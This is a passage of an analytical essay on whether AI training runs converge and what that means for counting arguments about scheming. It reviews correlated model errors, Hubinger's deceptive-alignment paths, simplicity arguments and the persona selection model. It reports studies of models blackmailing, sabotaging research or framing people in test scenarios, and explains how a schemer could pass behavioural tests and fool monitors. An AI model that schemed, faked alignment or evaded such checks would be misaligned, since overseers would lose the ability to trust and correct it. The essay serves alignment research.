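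Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both benchmark collections, as measured by CAPA, which adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that training after pretraining contributes to it.

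*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that, across 349 models on the HuggingFace leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often. Pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often.

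Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Faulty answer keys could also explain part of why more accurate models agree more on their errors. In an invented example, the key is wrong on 5 percent of questions, good models all give the same true answer to those questions, and they match on 40 percent of their other shared errors. Two models both marked wrong on 40 percent of questions would then match on 47.5 percent of those. Two models both marked wrong on only 10 percent would match on 70 percent, even though their real mistakes are no more alike.

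Open-ended questions have no answer key, but their answers are harder to score. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 such questions. They turned every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.81 and used several identical phrases when writing an advertisement for phone cases.

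Answers to unrelated questions are a poor comparison, though, because two answers to the same question, such as two advertisements for the same phone case, will have a lot in common anyway. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared question doesn't explain all of their similarity.

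Comparing the ideas in models' answers directly gives clearer evidence that different models answer alike. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. In Jiang and colleagues' data from 43 other models, the figure was 90.2 percent. Answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Neither study measured how often people compare time to a river.

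### What shared data and copying do to the comparison

All these companies train on much of the same web text and use similar methods, so it is hard to argue that greater capability alone makes their models more alike. This overlap matters less for predicting how a second training run would turn out, because a second run by the same company would use the same data and methods as the first.

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and that a run of company a's recipe answers "yes" with probability pₐ and a run of company b's with probability p_b. If the runs are independent, then

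disagreement between companies = average disagreement between reruns + (pₐ − p_b)²

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, the two companies' models disagree 26 percent of the time. Reruns disagree 18 percent of the time at one company and 32 percent at the other, an average of 25. The squared term can't be negative, so if two companies' models disagree on few questions, their own reruns must on average disagree on no more. Agreement between companies is therefore evidence that changing the seed changes few answers, but disagreement is much less informative about seeds because it could come entirely from the different recipes.

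The formula fails if the runs are not independent. If company b trained its model to copy company a's, the two models would agree even on answers that depended on company a's random seed. Jiang and colleagues suggest that synthetic training data may have caused the similarity they found. Nominally separate models may also sometimes have a common origin. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

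Companies can also introduce a shared influence by using AI models to score answers during training. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. Models trained with the same judge could therefore become more alike by picking up its accidental preferences.

Two models that give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of the questions they both get wrong still give different answers on the other 40 percent. These comparisons also cover only ordinary questions.

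### How tightly later training fixes behaviour

Anthropic has tested its Claude models in situations closer to those that matter for scheming. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in fictional scenarios where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

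| Extra training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 percent |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15 percent |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | 3 percent |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1 percent |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 percent |

The last two models did equally well on this test, but the one trained on advice did better on a broader automated audit. Both started from the same model, so this result is about the effect of training data, not of random seeds. But it shows that models can match on one test of misbehaviour and still behave differently elsewhere. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

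Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training covers too little, the model falls back on expectations about AI behaviour that it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. However, gaps in safety training need not make runs differ, because if every pretraining run absorbs the same expectations from the same stories, every run may fall back on the same bad behaviour.

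They also tested whether reinforcement learning erases earlier differences between models. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, then gave all four reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The three versions kept their advantage over the fourth. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports the opposite. Training on documents about misaligned AI made its model behave worse in closely related settings, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. The documents, models and tests all differed, so both results could be right. Whether later training removes a chance effect of pretraining may depend on the details of that later training.

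### The missing experiment

Researchers could test this directly by pretraining several frontier models with the same recipe but different seeds, then repeating the full later training several times on each. They would compare the finished models' answers on familiar questions, on new kinds of tasks and in scenarios like Anthropic's. Repeating both stages would show how much of the disagreement between models came from each, as Zhong and colleagues did with BERT. Comparing copies of each model saved before and after reinforcement learning would show whether that stage makes the runs more or less alike.

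Let P be the cost of pretraining one model and R the cost of its later training. Five pretraining runs with three rounds of later training each would cost

5P + 15R

If R were half of P, this would come to 12.5P, just over eight times the 1.5P the company spends on one model. Few companies would pay that much to measure variation.

A scaled-down series would be much cheaper, because training cost is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. A model with a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the data costs about a hundredth as much. Running the whole design at a tenth, a thirtieth and a hundredth of frontier scale would cost about 9 percent as much as training one frontier model, if the cost of later training shrinks in the same way. The results would show whether disagreement on unfamiliar inputs falls as models get larger under modern training, but applying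 them to full scale would still require extrapolation.

Researchers could learn little about rare outcomes from either version. Even if all five pretraining runs produced models that behaved well, the chance that another run would turn out badly could still be as high as 45 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Researchers would need 59 pretraining runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in 5 percent of runs at least once.

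## What a narrower set of solutions does to counting arguments

The counting argument starts from the claim that more schemers than non-schemers fit the training data. That claim could be true even if every training run reached the same solution. Scale and pretraining mainly affect the next step, the inference from this count to what training will probably produce.

Suppose that 1,000 models fit and 990 of them are schemers. If SGD drew one uniformly, two runs would reach the same model only 1 time in 1,000, so a developer whose runs all agreed could rule out a uniform draw. But if the developer didn't know which model the runs had reached, they could still spread their belief evenly over the 1,000 and put 99 percent on a schemer. The strict form of the argument can be read as a claim about how SGD behaves or about how to spread belief, and agreement between runs refutes only the first.

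### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope make that objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They apply the same reasoning to overfitting. A network that generalises has to give particular answers to new inputs, while one that has only memorised its training data can give any answers to them. Far more of the functions that fit the training data are therefore memorisers, so training should produce one. In practice, trained networks usually generalise.

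Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training data. Nearly all of them fail on most of the other problems, so the counting argument implies that the network should not generalise, but it did. The argument also implies that wider networks should generalise worse, because they can express more of these failing functions, but they usually generalise better.

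Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. When researchers rewarded a network for failing on held-out examples, it learned its training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 percent on new examples, where guessing would give 50. With ordinary training, the score was 98.5 percent.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, if a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, the chance that a cube is less than half a metre wide is 50 percent if we spread probability evenly over side length, but 12.5 percent if we spread it evenly over volume. Similarly, the probability that a model is a schemer is 50 percent if we divide models into schemers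 and non-schemers, 25 percent if we divide them into Carlsmith's four kinds, and nearly 100 percent if we divide them by individual goal.

A defender of counting arguments could say that goals are the right things to treat as equally likely. The philosopher Michael Huemer holds that this kind of indifference is legitimate only for variables that explain the others. If a model stored its goal in one place and had a planner that worked toward whatever goal was there, the goal would explain the model's behaviour. We could then treat goals as equally likely without doing the same for answers to addition problems, and the comparison with overfitting would fail.

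Belrose and Pope reject this picture. They regard a goal as a summary of learned habits, and argue that a planner able to serve any goal would take a lot of resources to build in training. Carlsmith replied that explicit goals seem to explain human behaviour, as when someone buys a ticket because they want to go to New York. How well this applies to AI models depends on how they come to plan, which can't be determined by philosophical argument.

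The essay concludes that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Removing an argument for a high probability does not justify such a low one, so the estimate needs other support. Belrose and Pope briefly argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. They add that deep networks act somewhat like collections of shallow ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. This second reason is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, since they can spread the chain over many passes through the network.

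### What the replies propose to count

Carlsmith accepted that his reasoning would have given overfitting a substantial probability, and thought this reasonable before anyone had checked. He extended the story of Bob and the restaurants by supposing that Bob's town also has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and that we learn Bob went golfing. Counting venues would have led us to expect a cinema, but it isn't clear that we should now ignore the number of restaurants when we guess where he eats.

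Carlsmith argued that to use the absence of overfitting as evidence against scheming, one has to name a property that SGD prefers and show that schemers lack it. Behaving consistently in training and afterwards is not such a property, because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout. Simplicity may not be one either, since a schemer's goal can be very simple. He also asked what should replace the principle of indifference in ordinary cases. If one of a town's 1,000 inhabitants is a murderer and we know nothing else, most of us would give each inhabitant a probability of about 0.1 percent, even though no random process picked the murderer.

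Carlsmith is right that the failure of one counting argument does not make all of them worthless. But overfitting and scheming both depend on which function SGD finds among those that fit the training data. Overfitting is therefore a closer comparison to scheming than Bob's golf is, and the failed prediction about it should reduce our trust in counting arguments about SGD more than the golf story suggests.

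Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He agreed that counting functions is unsound, and proposed counting the ways of implementing them instead. A simple function has many more implementations than a complex one, because it leaves more of the program free to vary.

For example, suppose that every program is 20 bits long and the training data lie on a straight line. A program that computes the line needs 5 bits, leaving 15 unused. A program that memorises the data needs 12 bits to store the training answers and 6 to specify its answers to other inputs, leaving 2 unused.

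| Kind of program | Different functions | Programs for each function | Total programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the line | 1 | 2^15 = 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Memorises | 2^6 = 64 | 2^2 = 4 | 256 |

Functions that memorise outnumber the line by 64 to 1, but if we count programs instead, those that compute the line outnumber those that memorise by 128 to 1. Counting programs therefore predicts generalisation, rather than the overfitting that counting functions wrongly predicts.

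The same method might still favour schemers. Steven Byrnes argued in the discussion of the essay that counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent. An honest model's program has to specify the right goal, but a schemer's program can leave the goal to whatever happens to be in the remaining bits. If specifying the right goal takes 30 bits and the extra reasoning for scheming takes 10, schemers have 20 more free bits and so about a million times as many programs. If the extra reasoning took 35 bits instead, honest programs would outnumber scheming ones by 32 to 1. Nobody has measured either quantity in a neural network.

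In a real network, the equivalent of counting programs is measuring the share of weight settings that produce each function, with each setting weighted by its probability at random initialisation. Mingard and colleagues' results support this measure, because it predicted which functions SGD reached in their small networks. Some duplicate weight settings hardly affect the comparison between an honest model and a schemer. Reordering the hidden units, for example, multiplies both counts by about the same factor. The comparison depends on how many weights each solution leaves free to vary, and how far they can vary.

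Hubinger said that he would be happy to count over network weights, but that nobody understands them well enough to do it effectively. Belrose replied that an argument based on the actual distribution of starting weights would not appeal to indifference, and so would not really be a counting argument. They disagree partly about what to call a counting argument, but they agree that counting functions gives no reason to expect a schemer. The case for expecting one therefore depends on a measure that nobody has calculated.

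Another exchange was about how far ordinary generalisation is evidence about goals. A commenter on the essay cited a video-game agent that learned to run right because the coin it was meant to collect was always at the right edge. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted the new data.

Byrnes replied that such an agent cannot scheme. If a model can scheme, *every* goal fits the training data, even when the data includes moved coins, because the model can collect coins as a means to something else. This is the strongest part of the reply. If only larger models can scheme, good generalisation in smaller models is weak evidence about how larger ones will behave. But the reply assumes that a capable model has already acquired some arbitrary long-term goal, which is part of what the argument was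 meant to establish.

### Little spread does not tell us the kind of solution

A narrow outcome distribution can suggest three claims: that training outcomes vary little, that training favours a particular kind of solution, and that this kind is not a schemer. Comparing runs with different seeds can support the first claim. Finding out which kind of solution training favours, and whether it is a schemer, requires examining the solutions themselves.

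The table shows four imaginary results of repeating a training run many times.

| What the runs produce | Spread in final goals | Share that are schemers |
|---|---|---|
| Every model wants what the developers want | None | 0 percent |
| Every model schemes to make paperclips | None | 100 percent |
| Every model schemes, each for a different goal | Large | 100 percent |
| The models want slightly different, harmless things within the episode | Large | 0 percent |

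We cannot infer the share of schemers from the spread in goals here. The models could also behave identically in training in all four cases, so measuring their behaviour on familiar inputs would not distinguish them.

The third row is close to what a uniform draw over goals would produce. Strong evidence that models' final goals rarely differ would therefore count against assuming such a draw. But existing experiments measure predictions, answers and representations, and schemers with very different goals could agree on all of these while pretending to be aligned.

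### Hubinger's two cases

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* considers a narrow distribution. Hubinger imagines two worlds, one with high path dependence and one with low path dependence, where similar runs converge on essentially the same simple model. He leaned slightly towards the low path dependence world but thought both were plausible.

In the talk, Hubinger assumes that training in both worlds is varied enough to force the model to understand exactly what the developers want. Three kinds of model could then do equally well. He illustrates them with an analogy about people who follow the Bible, which comes from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher.

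| Kind of model | Person in the analogy | Why it behaves well |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Jesus, who shares God's values | It has the developers' goal as its own |
| Corrigibly aligned | Martin Luther, who studies the Bible to find out what God wants | It wants to work out what the developers want and do it |
| Deceptively aligned | Blaise Pascal, who wants to avoid hell | It has another long-term goal and expects good behaviour to serve it |

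Under high path dependence, Hubinger asks which kind of model can be reached by the shortest and steepest path. Early in training, a model picks up rough goals that correlate with reward, such as moving to the right in the coin game. For the model to become internally aligned, these goals would have to become exact before it understood its own training. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely, because each further correction to a nearly correct goal improves performance less, while learning about the world still improves it a lot.

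A corrigibly aligned model replaces its rough goals with a pointer to whatever the developers want. The pointer has to be exact too. Hubinger compares the model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother. Each mistaken pointer lowers performance and needs another correction.

The deceptive path is shorter because training only has to turn the rough goals into long-term ones. A model that understands its training can then work out that it should behave well for now, and every improvement in its understanding immediately improves its score. After that, training puts almost no pressure on the goal to change, since any other long-term goal would lead to the same behaviour.

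This case depends on the order in which a model learns things and hardly on counting, so a narrower spread of solutions doesn't answer it directly. Hubinger considers only one path to each kind of model, and acknowledges that a full analysis would add up all the paths. The case also assumes that changing a goal's time horizon is an easy step, which the talk supports by reasoning alone.

Under low path dependence, the order no longer matters, and Hubinger asks which kind of model the training process favours overall. He makes a first estimate of simplicity by counting the possibilities within each kind, since the more a kind includes, the fewer bits it takes to specify one of them. A model can want exactly what the developers want in essentially one way and can point to what they want in several ways, but a huge number of long-term goals would lead it to act as if it shared their aims.

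Hubinger then compares the simplest member of each kind. All three need the same understanding of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ mainly in their goals. An internally aligned model has to specify everything the developers want, while a deceptive one can use the simplest long-term goal available. If the developers' goal becomes more complicated, the honest models become more complex but the deceptive one does not.

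A preference for solutions that compute quickly favours honest models, because a deceptive model has to work out on each occasion that playing along serves its goal. But Hubinger expects developers to move away from any strong preference for speed. The evidence for this is a double descent curve from translation models, where the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new data. That evidence is indirect, since the number of weights is only a rough guide to how much reasoning a solution needs.

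Hubinger's best guess is that training favours deception in both worlds, though by an unknown amount. Hubinger expresses this advantage in bits, and each bit doubles the odds in favour of deception. An advantage of 10 bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1, which Hubinger thinks a modest change to training might overcome. Overcoming 10,000 bits would require a fundamentally different way of training.

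The weakest step in the low-path-dependence case is its claim about how much information it takes to specify an honest goal. If a pretrained model already represents what people mean by helpfulness, a pointer to that concept may take only a few bits, perhaps fewer than the extra reasoning a schemer needs. Hubinger would answer that a nearly correct pointer still fails on some training examples. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about which kind they mean and about how SGD selects for it. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, he also judged that the extra thinking involved in scheming probably matters more than the advantage of a simpler goal.

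So strong evidence of a narrow spread of solutions would move the argument from one of Hubinger's cases to the other. The question would then be which simple solution training favours, and the number of alternatives would matter only as a rough guide to simplicity.

According to *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, low path dependence makes results more consistent between laboratories. But it also makes checks and corrections in the middle of training less reliable, because a late change can replace whatever the developers found or fixed.

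### Chance across runs and an observer's credence

A probability of scheming can mean either the share of training runs that would produce a schemer or how strongly an observer believes that a particular model will be one (the observer's credence). These can differ. If a coin has two identical faces and we don't know whether they are heads or tails, our credence in heads is 50 percent, but the share of tosses that land heads is either 0 or 100 percent.

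Suppose that five developers each train an advanced model and that our credence in scheming is 30 percent for each. If the runs are independent and each has a known 30 percent chance of producing a schemer, then

probability of at least one schemer = 1 − 0.7^5 = 83 percent

probability of five schemers = 0.3^5 = 0.24 percent

If all five runs must share one outcome, both probabilities are 30 percent. The expected number of schemers is 1.5 in either case.

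Between these extremes, the runs may all have the same unknown chance. The middle column of the table assumes that this chance is either 10 or 50 percent and that we find both equally likely, so our credence for any one model is still 30 percent.

| | Independent runs, known chance of 30 percent | Chance of either 10 or 50 percent | One shared outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one schemer among five | 83 percent | 69 percent | 30 percent |
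| Five schemers | 0.24 percent | 1.6 percent | 30 percent |
| Credence for the second model if the first is a schemer | 30 percent | 43 percent | 100 percent |
| Credence for the second model if the first is not | 30 percent | 24 percent | 0 percent |

The last two rows show how much we would learn about the other four runs from understanding one run completely. We would learn nothing if the runs are independent and the chance of the outcome is known, but everything if all five share the same outcome. Less spread therefore doesn't change our credence before we examine a run, but it makes examining one more informative.

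A real test would be less conclusive, because a schemer tries to pass it. Suppose that honest models always pass and schemers pass 90 percent of the time. After one pass, our credence in the shared case falls only from 30 percent to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) = 28 percent

Testing the other four models the same way may add little, since identical schemers would tend to pass for the same reason. A shared outcome helps only if researchers can understand a model without relying on its good behaviour.

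Whether runs share an outcome also changes which dangers are likely. If a single schemer could cause a disaster, independent runs are worse because they are much more likely to produce at least one. A shared outcome is worse if developers plan to use honest models to watch the others, because the chance of having no honest model rises from 0.24 percent to 30 percent. *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* concludes that when advanced systems resemble one another, the alignment of the first becomes critical because it is highly correlated with the alignment of later ones.

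Experiments on seeds do not show which column describes real developers, who use different data and methods and may also copy one another's models.

### Evidence about where outcomes concentrate

The hazy counting argument no longer holds if there is a further reason to think that training would avoid schemers. Evidence about which solutions training tends to reach could provide that reason, and if runs differ little, evidence from a few models also applies to many more. Low variation between runs weakens the argument only when combined with evidence that suggests training avoids schemers, and it would strengthen the argument if the evidence pointed to schemers.

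In the most developed proposal, *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model pretrained on human text learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the outcome is likely to be a recognisable kind of character with recognisable motives, so a count that treats every conceivable long-term goal alike gives far too much weight to goals that hardly any character in the text has.

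Some of the support comes from how models generalise. Emergent misalignment makes more sense if fine-tuning on insecure code raises the probability of the sort of character who would sabotage code than if it only teaches a coding habit. The proposal also explains why the effect disappears when the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since writing it is then no longer a sign of bad character. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on text saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, with no examples of its answers. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

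Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the models. Features that represent sycophancy or secrecy in human characters are active in pretraining text where people show those traits, and strengthening these features makes the Assistant sycophantic or secretive. A schemer could imitate a human-like character in its answers, but it is harder to explain why an alien planner would build its behaviour from the same features. Such a planner might still use them to make its performance convincing.

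Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether the content of pretraining text changes how models behave. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of writing about AI behaviour. Adding more synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models' behaviour noticeably worse, while adding more about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. This is good evidence that developers can shift which outcomes training tends to produce, by a method that does not depend on how many goals would fit the training data.

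The same experiment is a reason for caution, because the shift worked in both directions. Human text contains plenty of schemers, and many stories about AI are about deception. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model went on to name making paperclips as the goal. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that later training had rewarded this goal, and think the model drew on stories about AI. Because the phrase already mentioned a secret goal, the example doesn't show that the model had one, only that a scheming character is among those available to select.

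The tests are also limited because Tice and colleagues' models are small by current standards and a misalignment score measures only what a model does in the situations tested. A lower score could reflect a change in the whole character, or only in how it responds to situations that resemble the documents.

A more basic doubt is whether the character accounts for all of a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues contrast a picture in which the underlying network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own with one in which the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. In the second picture, the network would be a schemer whatever the character was like. They leave open which picture is closer to the truth. Anthropic's own summary, the *persona selection model*, adds that longer and more intensive later training might make models less like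 characters. Developers have been extending that part of training, so evidence from today's models may become a poorer guide to future ones.

A rough calculation shows how much this doubt matters. Suppose 5 percent of outcomes would be schemers if the character explains everything, and 99 percent if it doesn't and the old count applies. Someone who is 95 percent sure of the first case should put the probability of scheming at about 10 percent, half of which comes from the remaining doubt. Someone who is 70 percent sure should put it at 33 percent. Anyone who rejects the count altogether would replace the 99 percent with a much lower figure, so the doubt would matter less.
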